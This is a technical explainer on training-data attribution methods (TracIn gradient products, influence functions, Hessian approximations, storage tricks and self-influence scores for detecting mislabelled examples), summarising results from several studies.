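Each word's gradient depends on context because it has passed back through all the layers above, so the formula does more than count shared words. Yeh and colleagues compared sentence pairs containing "not". The word's gradient product was 0.34 when both examples used it to negate something and had the same label, but −0.05 when one of them used it in "not only … but". Splitting the sum by word also shows which word is responsible for a score. For one toxic comment, a training comment labelled non-toxic was an opponent with a score of −9.2, of which the shared word "lazy" contributed −7.6.

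They tested the scores by removing each query's strongest proponents from the training data, retraining the model and recording the change in its prediction for the correct class. They did the same with opponents. If the scores are good, the prediction should fall sharply when proponents are removed and rise sharply when opponents are. The table gives changes averaged over several numbers of removed examples, from 10 to 100 for toxic comments and news, and from 20 to 5,000 for the much larger sentence-pair dataset.

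| Task and model | Proponents removed: last layer | Proponents removed: embeddings | Opponents removed: last layer | Opponents removed: embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments, BERT-small | −0.013 | −0.100 | 0.023 | 0.149 |
| News topics, BERT-small | −0.021 | −0.166 | 0.028 | 0.130 |
| Sentence pairs, BERT-base (ten positions) | 0.006 | −0.198 | 0.026 | 0.169 |
| Toxic comments, RoBERTa | 0.001 | −0.030 | 0.003 | 0.033 |

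On the first two tasks, removing 10 examples chosen with the embeddings changed the prediction more than removing 100 chosen with the last layer. Some of the advantage comes from matching words. A baseline that multiplied the similarity of the two messages' wording by the similarity of their error signals scored −0.067 and 0.063 on toxic comments with BERT-small, well ahead of the last layer but behind the embeddings.

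A score that relies on shared words would be seriously flawed for finding insults that avoid the usual vocabulary. Yeh and colleagues tested for this by searching only the 5,000 training comments, out of 50,000, that had the least wording in common with each query. The embedding scores still did better than the last layer, with changes of −0.018 and 0.026 against −0.006 and 0.010, but these changes are only about a fifth as large as those in the main experiment. The signal came from the markers that open and close every input and from other very common tokens, and it disappeared without them.

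Vitel and Chhabra dispute both the explanation and the choice of layer. They added label noise to eight language datasets, fine-tuned four models on them, removed the 30% of training examples with the lowest influence and retrained. A layer's cancellation ratio had little or no correlation with how well its scores worked. They also prove that including a parameter with high cancellation can widen the gap between a noisy example's score and a clean one's. For the gradient product, the embedding layer worked best on RoBERTa-Large, the smallest model, but early or middle attention layers were generally better on the larger ones. On Llama-3.2 1B, no combination of layer and method did better than removing examples at random.

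The two papers agree that the last layer does badly when scores are averaged. Vitel and Chhabra then tried a voting rule in which each validation example gives $k$ votes to the training example with the lowest score, $k-1$ to the next, and so on. This moved the gradient product on the last layer of Mistral 7B from twelfth place to joint first among the combinations they compared. The last layer may therefore contain useful information that a few very large scores obscure in the average. Voting requires several validation examples, so Yeh and colleagues' deletion results are more relevant for a single query.

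### Long gradients

Cosine similarity divides the gradient product by the lengths of both gradients. This keeps training examples from ranking high only because their gradients are long, as misclassified articles did in the Wikipedia experiment. At a single checkpoint, only dividing by the training example's gradient length affects the ranking, because the query's gradient length is the same for every training example.

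Suppose the query's gradient is (−0.5, 0) and two training examples have gradients (−0.2, 0) and (−0.6, 0.8). The gradient products are 0.10 and 0.30, so the second example ranks higher. The cosine similarities are 1.0 and 0.6, so the first example ranks higher by that measure because its gradient points in the same direction as the query's.

The length of a gradient is partly a nuisance, but it also grows with the model's error on the example, and a large error is one sign of a wrong label. Cosine similarity ignores length, so it discards this evidence. It is also useless for self-influence, since every gradient has a cosine similarity of 1 with itself.

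| Score | What it discards | Effect on the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Raw product | Nothing | Examples with long gradients recur across queries |
| Cosine at each checkpoint, then summed | Size of the error, and differences in gradient length between checkpoints | Small errors count as much as large ones, and a converged checkpoint can count as much as an informative one |
| Summed score divided by the square root of both self-influences | Overall gradient length | Checkpoints with longer gradients still count for more |
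| Votes or ranks from many queries | Size of the scores | No single query or example can dominate |

Yeh and colleagues used the third of these scores to group suspicious news stories that appeared to share a labelling mistake.

For text, the gradient of a response is usually an average over its tokens, the words or word pieces that the model processes. Xia and colleagues found that longer responses tend to have smaller gradients, so the raw product favoured short responses. They switched to cosine similarity because models trained on the raw product's selections performed markedly worse.

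*Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (Isonuma and Titov, 2024) tested the options against retraining. Isonuma and Titov trained a 125-million-parameter language model on eight text collections, then retrained it without each collection in turn. The table shows how well each score correlated with the resulting change in loss on three kinds of harmful text, when all eight collections were the same size.

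| Test text | Raw product, last checkpoint | Cosine, last checkpoint | Raw product, several checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | −0.12 | −0.05 | 0.21 |
| Biased | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.08 |
| False | 0.16 | 0.45 | 0.59 |

Cosine similarity beat the raw product in all three rows, and in two of three when the collections differed in size. Using more checkpoints improved results for toxic and false text but worsened them for biased text. For toxic text, all three correlations were negative when the sizes differed. The experiment concerns whole collections, so it is only indirect evidence about ranking single examples, but it gives little reason to trust any one scaling in every case.

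The raw product is the natural choice for self-influence. Computing both scores is worthwhile when searching with a query, because an example that ranks high only on the raw product may just have a gradient with a large norm.

### Storage and search

A reviewer with many queries will want to compute the training gradients once and keep them. With BERT-base, five checkpoints and 50,000 training messages in two classes, that means storing 250,000 gradients at four bytes per number.

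| Stored for each message at each checkpoint | Numbers | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Full gradient | 110 million | 110 terabytes |
| Random projection | 8,192 | 8.2 gigabytes |
| Embedding gradients at ten word positions | 7,680 | 7.7 gigabytes |
| Last-layer gradient | 1,536 | 1.5 gigabytes |
| Last layer's input and error signal | 770 | 0.8 gigabytes |

Random projection multiplies each gradient of $p$ entries by the same random matrix $G$ with $d$ rows, which leaves only $d$ numbers. Pruthi and colleagues draw the entries from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance $1/d$. The product of two projected gradients then equals the true product on average:

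$$\mathbb{E}\left[(G\,g(z))\cdot(G\,g(z'))\right]=g(z)\cdot g(z')$$

The typical error for two unrelated gradients is the product of their lengths divided by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions. As a cosine similarity, this is about 0.01 with 8,192 dimensions and 0.03 with 1,024. Examples with nearly equal scores may swap places in the ranking, but a strongly aligned example will seldom fall far. According to a survey, *Unifying Data, Memory, and Compute Efficiency in LLM training* (2026), LESS uses 8,192 dimensions by default, and tests of the trade-off between accuracy and memory went down to 1,024.

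Larger models need a further reduction in gradient storage. Xia and colleagues worked with about 270,000 examples, four checkpoints and, among other models, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2-7B. Full gradients for that model, at four bytes per number, would take up about 30 petabytes. They trained only LoRA adapters, small matrices added to a frozen model, which cut each gradient to less than 2% of the model's size. Projecting these gradients to 8,192 dimensions brings the total to about 35 gigabytes.

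In the last row of the table, factorising a linear layer's gradient saves storage as well as computation. Storing the input (768 numbers) and the error signal (2 numbers) takes 770 numbers instead of 1,536, with no loss of information. In layers that process every token separately, the saving depends on the number of tokens, because the gradient is a sum over tokens and each token needs its own pair.

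Storing the parts separately does not suit fast nearest-neighbour search, which finds the stored vectors whose dot product with a query vector is largest, without checking every one. To use such a search, Pruthi and colleagues join an example's gradients from all checkpoints into one long vector, so that a single dot product computes the whole sum over checkpoints. For linear layers, they project the input and the error signal with two small random matrices and multiply the results, which gives a searchable vector without forming the full gradient.

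Pruthi and colleagues, Yeh and colleagues and Xia and colleagues have all released code for their methods.

### Models trained with Adam

The plain gradient product is less accurate for models trained with Adam or its variant AdamW. Xia and colleagues correct for this by replacing the training example's gradient with the step that Adam would take on it:

$$\text{Inf}_{\text{Adam}}(z,z')=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\bar\eta_i\cos\left(g_{t_i}(z'),\,\Gamma_{t_i}(z)\right)$$

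$\Gamma_{t_i}(z)$ is Adam's step for $z$ before scaling by the learning rate, and $\bar\eta_i$ is the average learning rate in that epoch. The score still uses the query's ordinary gradient because it estimates how a step would change the query's loss. Computing $\Gamma$ requires Adam's running averages, so anyone who plans to use this score should save the optimiser's state with each checkpoint.

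Correcting for Adam's updates can make a large difference to a search. Ding and colleagues had a language model paraphrase training passages, then used each paraphrase as a query to find the original among roughly 1,000 passages. Scores based on plain gradient products ranked the original 150th on average, while scores based on Adam's updates ranked it about 7th. Even when the query repeated part of the original word for word, the average ranks were 166 with plain gradient products and 3 with Adam's updates.

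Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, studied the errors of such methods more systematically. They sort them into three kinds:

- Config-level errors arise when the formula does not match the actual training procedure, for example its optimiser, minibatches or learning-rate schedule.
- Algorithm-level errors come from approximations such as the first-order estimate.
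- System-level errors come from rounding and from hardware that does not repeat a calculation exactly. They were small.

To get a true value for comparison, Deng and colleagues removed one example from a single training step, repeated the rest of the run and measured the change in the final loss on a validation example. Their baseline was SGD-influence, a method related to TracIn that assumes plain gradient descent but also follows an example's effect through all later steps. They derived AdamW-influence, which also follows the effect through AdamW's running averages. The table gives rank correlations with the true values for models trained with AdamW, at the highest and lowest learning rates in their main comparison.

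| Model and data | Learning rate | SGD-influence | AdamW-influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, MNIST | 0.001 | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| | 0.00001 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| | 0.00001 | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.0001 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| | 0.00001 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, instructions | 0.000006 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| | 0.0000005 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

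Matching the influence formula to the optimiser helped in every row. It also helped when Deng and colleagues trained the small MNIST network with plain gradient descent at a learning rate of 0.001, where SGD-influence reached 0.71 and AdamW-influence only 0.05. But a matched formula was still unreliable at high learning rates, where each step is too large for the first-order estimate. Errors also build up over later steps, so the estimates were best for examples used near the end of training. Deng and colleagues also derive a formula that predicts, without retraining, which examples have the largest errors. Its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.89 with the actual errors.

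AdamW-influence needs about three times the computation and working memory of SGD-influence. It also rules out random projection, because AdamW scales each parameter separately and projection mixes the parameters. Deng and colleagues instead keep a random subset of the parameters and, for language models, average the scores from ten subsets. LESS can use random projection because it computes Adam's step before projecting it and does not track the step's effect on later training.

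Deng and colleagues tested TracIn itself only on data selection, so these correlations do not measure it. They used each method to choose training examples for Llama 3.2 1B, then calculated perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, on held-out questions. With half the data and full fine-tuning, TracIn's selection gave a perplexity of 2.15 and AdamW-influence's gave 1.96, with both methods applied after a complete training run. TracIn had the worst result in all four configurations. The optimiser is only one possible reason, because AdamW-influence, unlike TracIn, also accounts for later training steps.

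## How the score differs from influence functions

A gradient product estimates how one training step on an example changes the query's loss. An influence function estimates what the optimal parameters would be if that example counted slightly more in training. Statisticians applied influence functions to linear models in the 1970s, and *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapted them to neural networks. The two formulas differ by one matrix, which can reverse the ranking of training examples.

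### Deriving the formula

Let $R(w)$ be the average loss over the $n$ training examples and $\hat w$ the parameters that minimise it. Giving one example $z$ a small extra weight $\epsilon$ moves the minimum to

$$\hat w_{\epsilon}=\arg\min_w\left[R(w)+\epsilon\,\ell(w,z)\right]$$

The gradient is zero at a minimum, so $\nabla R(\hat w_\epsilon)+\epsilon\nabla\ell(\hat w_\epsilon,z)=0$. Write $\Delta$ for the move from $\hat w$ to $\hat w_\epsilon$. The gradient of $R$ was zero at $\hat w$, and the Hessian $H$ gives the rate at which it changes, so after a small move it is about $H\Delta$. The gradient of $z$ has hardly changed from $g(z)$. This leaves $H\Delta+\epsilon g(z)\approx 0$, or

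$$\Delta\approx-\epsilon H^{-1}g(z)$$

The query's loss changes by $g(z')\cdot\Delta$. Dividing by $\epsilon$ gives Koh and Liang's score:

$$\mathcal I(z,z')=-g(z')^\top H^{-1}g(z)$$

Their sign is the opposite of TracIn's. A positive value means that extra weight on $z$ raises the query's loss, so opponents score above zero and proponents below. Anyone who computes self-influence with this formula and sorts from highest to lowest will put the likeliest errors last. Dropping the minus sign gives a score that matches TracIn's convention:

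$$\text{Inf}(z,z')=g(z')^\top H^{-1}g(z)$$

Removing an example changes its weight by $-1/n$, so removing a proponent should raise the query's loss by about $\text{Inf}/n$. If $H$ were the identity matrix, $\text{Inf}$ would be the plain gradient product at one checkpoint.

### What the inverse Hessian does

Suppose a model has two parameters, the query's gradient is (1, 1), and the Hessian is diagonal with entries 10 and 0.1. Its inverse is then diagonal with entries 0.1 and 10. Consider two training examples, C and D.

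| Example | Gradient | Plain product | With inverse Hessian |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.1 |
| D | (0, 0.5) | 0.5 | 5 |

The plain product ranks C first, but including the inverse Hessian puts D first by a factor of 50. The average loss rises steeply along the first parameter, so the other training examples soon stop C from moving it. The loss is nearly flat along the second parameter, so D can move that one much further before the other examples stop it. Koh and Liang call this effect the "resistance" of the other training points.

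In a word-based classifier, the flat directions correspond to rare words. Ignoring co-occurrence between words, the curvature for a word is the average of $p(1-p)$ over all training messages, with messages that lack the word counted as zero. If every prediction is 0.5, a word in every message has a curvature of 0.25, and a word in one message per thousand has a curvature of 0.00025. The inverse Hessian multiplies the first word's share of the score by 4 and the second's by 4,000. If "Tuesday" had been rare in the toy dataset, it would have dominated message B's score.

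Influence functions boost training examples with rare features, which can help an investigator. Koh and Liang trained a classifier on 20,000 diabetic patients to predict readmission to hospital. They deliberately left only four children in the training data, three of whom had been readmitted, and the model then misjudged many children in the test set. For one of these test children, the four training children were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patients. Inspecting the model's coefficients would not have singled out the children, because 14 of the 127 features had a larger coefficient than the feature marking a child. However, influence functions give correct examples with rare features the same boost as wrong ones.

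Koh and Liang also found that the inverse Hessian can change the sign of a score. They trained a classifier to tell handwritten 1s from 7s. Pixel values are never negative, so the similarity of two inputs can't be either, and in a two-class classifier all examples with the same label have errors of the same sign. Every 7 is therefore a proponent of every other 7 if the score leaves out the inverse Hessian. When they included it, many 7s were opponents of the 7 they used as a query. TracIn also scores every example as a proponent of others with the same label when it uses only the last layer of a two-class network and the inputs to that layer are never negative. This matters little in a search for wrong labels, because the wrong label makes the example an opponent, but such a score can't find a correctly labelled 7 that makes the model worse at recognising 7s.

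### Approximating the inverse

The Hessian has one entry for every pair of parameters, so storing it for BERT-base would take about 48 petabytes. Koh and Liang avoid forming it. For each query, they estimate the vector $H^{-1}g(z')$ once, then take its dot product with every training gradient. The estimate needs only products of the Hessian with a vector, each of which takes about as much computation as a gradient.

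One way to get it is conjugate gradients, an iterative solver that passes through the whole training set at each iteration. The other is LiSSA, which samples the data instead. It starts from the query's gradient and repeats

$$r_j=g(z')+(I-\alpha H)\,r_{j-1},\qquad r_0=g(z')$$

with a fresh sample of training examples standing in for $H$ each time. If the scale $\alpha$ is small enough, $\alpha r_j$ approaches $H^{-1}g(z')$. The table follows the scores of C and D with $\alpha=0.05$ and the true Hessian.

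| Iterations | Score of C | Score of D |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.050 | 0.025 |
| 10 | 0.100 | 0.268 |
| 100 | 0.100 | 1.99 |
| 1,000 | 0.100 | 4.97 |
| Exact inverse | 0.100 | 5.00 |

With no iterations, LiSSA gives the gradient product times a constant. Its estimate converges almost at once in the steep direction but takes about a thousand iterations in the flat one, so stopping early gives a score between the gradient product and the influence function. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, say that LiSSA often needs thousands of iterations. On a simple MNIST classifier, Koh and Liang averaged ten runs of 5,000 iterations each. A single run was noisier but still identified the most influential examples.

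A network's Hessian may also have negative curvature in some directions, because training rarely stops at a true minimum. If D's direction had a curvature of −0.1 instead of 0.1, its score would be −5, and the strongest proponent would become the strongest opponent. The usual remedy is damping, which adds a constant $\lambda$ to every diagonal entry before inverting. A damping of 0.2 would bring D's score back to 5, but 0.11 would make it 50. Many people also replace the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton Hessian, an approximation that has no negative curvature, before damping.

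Heavy damping can also make influence functions rank examples in the same order as the plain gradient products, because the damping outweighs the curvature. For the original Hessian, with 10 and 0.1 on the diagonal, a damping of 1 gives C a score of 0.09 and D a score of 0.45. A damping of 100 gives C 0.009 and D 0.005, which is the order of the plain products. The choice of $\lambda$ therefore partly determines which of the two methods is in use.

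The shortcut that takes the least computation is to treat everything below the last layer as fixed, so that the Hessian is small enough to invert directly. Pruthi and colleagues did this for CIFAR-10. On their smaller MNIST network they used all the parameters and estimated a compressed version of the inverse by gradient descent. This sometimes failed to converge, and the scores were noisy until they lowered the learning rate and enlarged the batches, which made it slow. A newer approximation, EK-FAC, replaces each layer's block of the Hessian with two small matrices that are easy to invert. Zhu and Cangelosi expect its error to be much smaller than LiSSA's on large models.

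Self-influence makes the cost worse, because a method that solves for one query at a time has to start again for every training example.

### Duplicates and unfinished training

TracIn tracks influence over the course of training, whereas an influence function estimates the effect of a small change at the end of training. Pruthi and colleagues give two reasons to prefer TracIn's approach.

The first concerns duplicates. They argue that deleting one of several copies of an example changes almost nothing, even if the copies together matter a great deal. We can check this with a one-parameter model whose loss is $\tfrac12(w-y)^2$, where $w$ is the parameter and $y$ is the label. One training example has the label 0, and all the others are copies of an example with the label 1. The query also has the label 1.

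| Quantity | 1 copy | 10 copies |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient product of a copy with the query, at $w=0$ | 1 | 1 |
| The same product at the optimum | 0.25 | 0.0083 |
| Influence-function estimate for removing one copy | 0.125 | 0.00075 |
| Actual rise in the query's loss from removing one copy | 0.375 | 0.00087 |
| Actual rise from removing every copy | 0.375 | 0.496 |

When an example has ten copies, the influence function closely estimates the effect of removing one of them, but it does not show that removing all ten would raise the loss by 0.496. At the start of training, the gradient product is as large for each of the ten copies as for a single one. At the optimum it is thirty times smaller, because the copies have already pulled the model towards their label. TracIn's advantage on duplicates therefore comes from early checkpoints, and keeping only the final model loses most of it. This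 matters for systematic errors such as the memos filed as letters in RVL-CDIP.

Their other objection is that the derivation assumes an optimum, and people rarely train large networks until they reach one. Influence functions can still work without one, though. Koh and Liang show that, close to a minimum, stopping early adds roughly the same constant to every example's estimated parameter change, so it doesn't affect the ranking for a given query. They also tested influence functions on a small convolutional network, a type of image classifier, with 2,616 parameters, which had not converged after 500,000 iterations and whose Hessian had negative curvature. With a damping of 0.01, the predicted changes in loss had a correlation of 0.86 with the actual changes after they removed examples and continued training. The objection is more serious for bigger networks.

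### Do influence functions predict retraining?

In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) compared influence scores with retraining on a range of networks. They removed one training example at a time, continued training from the finished model, and recorded the change in the query's loss. Their smallest network sorted 150 iris flowers into three species. The rank correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.97 when they trained it with weight decay, a penalty on large parameters that adds curvature, and 0.51 when they trained it without the penalty.

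The table gives their rank correlations for image networks trained with weight decay, from the smallest network to the deepest. One query was the test picture with the highest loss, and the other was a picture with the median loss.

| Network | MNIST, highest loss | MNIST, median loss | CIFAR-10, highest loss | CIFAR-10, median loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional | 0.87 | 0.82 | – | – |
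| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| VGG14 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| ResNet18 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| ResNet50 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.09 |

Each figure rests on one query and 40 training examples, so small differences mean little, but the decline from top to bottom is clear. On ImageNet, both queries tested gave correlations below 0.15. The retraining itself may explain these low values. Two more epochs on the complete training set changed the loss on one query by 0.679, which could easily hide the effect of removing one image out of 1.2 million.

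(*Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (2017) describes a separate weakness, which is that a tiny change to the query's input can change its influence scores. The change acts through the query's gradient, so TracIn is exposed to it too.)

Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, repeated the iris experiment 50 times for each network size and found no significant effect of depth or width. The correlation did fall sharply on larger image networks, but they attribute this to the test. When they continued training on MNIST with an example removed, the query's loss changed erratically, a sign that the network had left its old minimum, and an influence function can't predict changes of that kind.

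Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, worked out where the mismatch comes from. They split the distance between an influence estimate and full retraining into five parts:

- The warm-start gap separates retraining from scratch from continuing with the trained model, since a network has many minima.
- The proximity gap comes from damping, which acts as a penalty for moving away from the current parameters.
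- The non-convergence gap is the effect of simply training for longer.
- The linearisation error comes from treating the response to a removal as a straight line.
- The solver error comes from LiSSA's imperfect inverse.

Measured by how far the network's outputs moved, the first three were 4.4, 4.1 and 4.9 for a ResNet-20 trained on MNIST, and the last two were 0.001 and 0.002. Only the last two are errors in the calculation. The first three arise because retraining measures something different from what influence functions estimate.

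Bae and colleagues then wrote down the question that influence functions do answer. They call it the proximal Bregman response function, or PBRF. Starting from the trained parameters $w_s$, it finds

$$\arg\min_w\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}D_i(w,w_s)-\epsilon\,\ell(w,z)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w-w_s\rVert^2$$

where $D_i$ measures how far the prediction on training example $i$ has moved from the trained model's. The second term rewards the model for getting worse at $z$, and the last holds the parameters near where they were. In effect, the model forgets one example while keeping its other predictions as they are. The table gives the rank correlation of influence scores with each alternative on MNIST.

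| Network | Retrained from scratch | Training continued | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

Bae and colleagues removed 20 randomly chosen training examples, most of which probably had tiny effects. That may be one reason why their correlations with retraining are even lower than those of Basu and colleagues, who tested the 40 highest-scoring examples. Bae and colleagues also continued training twice, once with the example and once without, and subtracted one result from the other to cancel the effect of longer training. On the fully connected MNIST network, this raised the rank correlation for scores computed from the ordinary Hessian from −0.14 to 0.53.

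Their reply convincingly defends the arithmetic, but it is less help to someone who wants to know whether deleting an example will improve the next model. That depends on what happens after retraining, which the scores barely correlate with. The correlation is stronger when many examples are removed at once. Zhu and Cangelosi trained networks on 100 random halves of the training data and added up influence scores to predict the networks' outputs. The rank correlation between predicted and actual outputs was between 0.43 and 0.50 on four image datasets, including two with large modern networks.

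### Two rankings of the same data

If the two methods measure different things, their rankings should differ even without calculation errors. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* on FashionMNIST, a set of small clothing pictures, using a classifier simple enough to have a single optimum and an accurately computable Hessian. Starting from that optimum, they measured, without a first-order approximation, how one gradient step on each of 1,000 training pictures changed the loss on a query. They compared the resulting ranking of the pictures with the ranking from the inverse Hessian, and repeated this for 1,000 queries.

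The measure of agreement is Kendall's tau, the share of pairs that appear in the same order in both rankings minus the share that appear in opposite orders. The CIFAR-10 row comes from a small convolutional network.

| Compared with one exact step | Kendall's tau | Overlap of top 5% | Same sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five steps, FashionMNIST | 0.957 | 0.914 | 0.992 |
| Inverse Hessian, FashionMNIST | 0.043 | 0.384 | 0.517 |
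| Inverse Hessian, CIFAR-10 | 0.058 | 0.283 | 0.529 |

A tau of 0.043 means that the two rankings agreed on about 52% of pairs, when chance alone would give 50%. The inverse-Hessian score was a linear estimate with a damping of 0.01. The damping is unlikely to have caused the disagreement, because it pulls a score towards the gradient product. The linear estimate does not seem to be the cause either. When Li, Zhao and colleagues gave a picture slightly more weight and re-optimised, the resulting ranking had a tau of 0.98 with the one from removing pictures. On a model this simple, reweighting at the optimum is a good guide to the effect of deletion, unlike a single gradient step.

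The two rankings agree more closely at the top. Their top 5% had 38% of examples in common, compared with the 5% expected from unrelated rankings. This is likely because both scores grow with the training example's error, so badly fitted pictures rank high in both. A reviewer who reads only the first few hundred items would therefore see many of the same examples with either method, but also many different ones.

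### The case for dropping the Hessian

For a reviewer who wants a list of suspicious examples, the gradient product has several advantages over influence functions. It needs no solver, damping or assumption about where training stopped, and it can use early checkpoints, where duplicated errors still have large gradients. The main benefit of using the Hessian is a forecast of what deletion would do, which is unreliable in deep networks. Pruthi and colleagues also recovered wrong labels faster with TracIn than with influence functions on MNIST and CIFAR-10, though in tests with a trusted set the better method depends on how one scores the query.

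The Hessian is worth keeping for a simple model trained to its optimum, including a classifier fitted on top of a frozen network, because its inverse is practical to compute and influence functions accurately predict the effect of removing a training example. The inverse also reduces the weight of features that nearly all examples share, which inflate the plain gradient product.

Representer points, a third method from 2018, also avoid the Hessian but still need an optimum. They rely on a theorem that if the last layer is trained to convergence with a penalty on large parameters, the model's score for a class is a sum over training examples. Each term is the similarity between the query's and the training example's inputs to that layer, multiplied by the training example's error. This resembles the last-layer gradient product without the query's error, so it explains a prediction score and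 not a loss. Pruthi and colleagues object that the last layer must first be retrained, which changes the model under investigation, and that the method ignores what the lower layers learned. Li, Zhao and colleagues tried a score of this type on CIFAR-10 with a fifth of the labels altered, and it reached an AUPRC of 0.337, against 0.218 for similarity alone and about 0.2 for chance.

### Flipped labels on digits and chest X-rays

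Influence functions can find wrong labels even when they predict the effects of retraining poorly. In *Detecting Labeling Bias Using Influence Functions*, Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli (2026) tested them on errors confined to one class, as when annotators keep missing the same condition. They took the 4s and 9s from MNIST, relabelled 20% of the 9s as 4s and trained a network with three convolutional layers. They averaged each training image's influence over the test images the network misclassified. They kept only the diagonal of the Hessian, which makes it trivial to invert.

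A cut-off of 0.5 on Koh and Liang's scale, where opponents are positive, caught almost 90% of the flipped labels and flagged 0.40% of the correct ones. About 1,190 of the 11,791 pictures had flipped labels, so a reviewer would have had to check about 1,100 pictures, about 96% of them mislabelled. For one misclassified 9, the ten strongest opponents all had flipped labels.

The method did much worse on CheXpert, a large collection of chest X-rays. Jørgensen and colleagues changed 20% of the positive labels for pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, to negative. They trained a ResNet18 with 11 million parameters and used the full Hessian of its last layer only. Flipped X-rays still tended to score higher, but many correctly labelled ones scored just as high. In the one case they illustrate, three of the ten strongest opponents were flipped, and some of the others were scans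 with odd patterns or artefacts. If about half the original labels were positive, roughly a tenth of the training labels were wrong, and ten X-rays drawn at random would include three or more mislabelled ones about 7% of the time.

Jørgensen and colleagues suggest that the last-layer shortcut and the difficulty of the images may both have hurt the results. The dataset, the network and the treatment of the Hessian all changed between the two experiments, so the experiments don't show how much each contributed. The researchers also didn't run a plain gradient product on the same data, so it's unclear how much, if any, of the success on MNIST came from the Hessian.

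## Finding wrong labels by self-influence

A reviewer who has no checked labels, and no particular prediction to explain, can still score every training example by using it as its own query. The two gradients in each product are then identical, so the TracIn score becomes a weighted sum of squared gradient norms:

$$\text{TracInCP}(z,z)=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\eta_i\,\lVert g_{t_i}(z)\rVert^2$$

A square can't be negative, so every example is a proponent of itself and only the size of its score is informative. Pruthi and colleagues expect mislabelled examples to have the largest scores because they are outliers. They contradict what the model learns from the rest of the data, as message B does in the two-message example.

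### What the squared norm measures

In the last layer, the gradient is the layer's input $x$ multiplied by the error signal, so its squared norm is the product of two squared lengths. For a standard classifier that gives class $c$ the probability $p_c$ and has the recorded label $y$,

$$\lVert g(z)\rVert^2=\lVert x\rVert^2\Big[(1-p_y)^2+\sum_{c\neq y}p_c^2\Big]$$

The loss on the same example is $-\ln p_y$. Both quantities rise as the model gives less probability to the recorded label, so they rank examples in much the same order. The table compares them for a classifier with ten classes, leaving out the length of the input.

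| Probability of recorded label | Where the rest goes | Loss | Squared error signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | One other class | 6.91 | 2.00 |
| 0.1 | One other class | 2.30 | 1.62 |
| 0.1 | Evenly over nine classes | 2.30 | 0.90 |
| 0.95 | One other class | 0.051 | 0.005 |
| 0.999 | One other class | 0.001 | 0.000002 |

The second and third rows have the same loss, but the squared error is nearly twice as large when the model favours one other class. This difference is useful because a confident prediction of another class suggests a wrong label more strongly than general uncertainty does.

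The more important change is between the last two rows, where the model goes from fitting a label well to fitting it almost perfectly. The loss falls by a factor of about 50 and the squared error by a factor of 2,500. A sum over the whole run therefore comes mostly from the checkpoints where the model's prediction still differed from the label.

A model's prediction can also differ from a correct label. *Scaling Up Influence Functions* (2021) shows images from the 10% of ImageNet with the highest self-influence, computed with influence functions. These images were either mislabelled or ambiguous, with cluttered backgrounds and several objects.

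### The 2020 tests

Pruthi and colleagues trained a ResNet-56 network on the original CIFAR-10 labels. For 10% of the pictures, they replaced the label with the wrong class to which this network gave the highest probability, then trained again on the altered data. These errors resemble an annotator's mistakes more than random labels do. They computed self-influence from last-layer gradients at nine checkpoints and sorted the pictures by this score, from highest to lowest.

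The top 20% of the TracIn ranking contained more than 80% of the altered labels, compared with less than 50% for influence functions or representer points. A reviewer using TracIn would check 10,000 images to find a little over 4,000 errors, a precision of just over 40%, whereas a random order would give 10%. Correcting the errors in any given share of the ranking also improved test accuracy more with TracIn than with the other two methods.

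On MNIST, TracIn again outperformed the other methods when all parameters were included. Scoring examples at every training step instead of at a few checkpoints found the wrong labels only slightly faster.

These tests compared influence methods and did not include the loss itself. When conference reviewers asked about loss-based selection and other methods for noisy labels, Pruthi and colleagues replied in their *Author Response* that the test was meant only to compare influence techniques. They did not claim that TracIn was the best way to deal with mislabelled data. They also conceded that the rival influence methods might benefit from using several checkpoints, though they would still be harder to implement. So the 2020 result doesn't show how much of TracIn's advantage came from gradient products and how much from using nine checkpoints.

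Later comparisons have the same limitation. *f-INE* (2025) tested a new influence method on MNIST with 20% of labels wrong. The method performed almost the same as TracIn and recovered more errors on average than influence functions did. *Integrated Influence* (2025) used only 1,000 training examples each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, with 10% of labels flipped, and found similar AUROCs for all the attribution methods it tested.

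### After the network has fitted the errors

A November 2026 study by Li and colleagues at the University of Sydney does include the loss. They fine-tuned two image networks pretrained on ImageNet, ViT-S and ConvNeXt-T. Training lasted 40 epochs, long enough for the networks to predict 99–100% of the wrong human labels, and they saved checkpoints after epochs 2, 5, 10, 20 and 40. They scored 5,000 randomly chosen training images using gradients from the last four blocks of each network instead of the final layer, and averaged the results of five runs.

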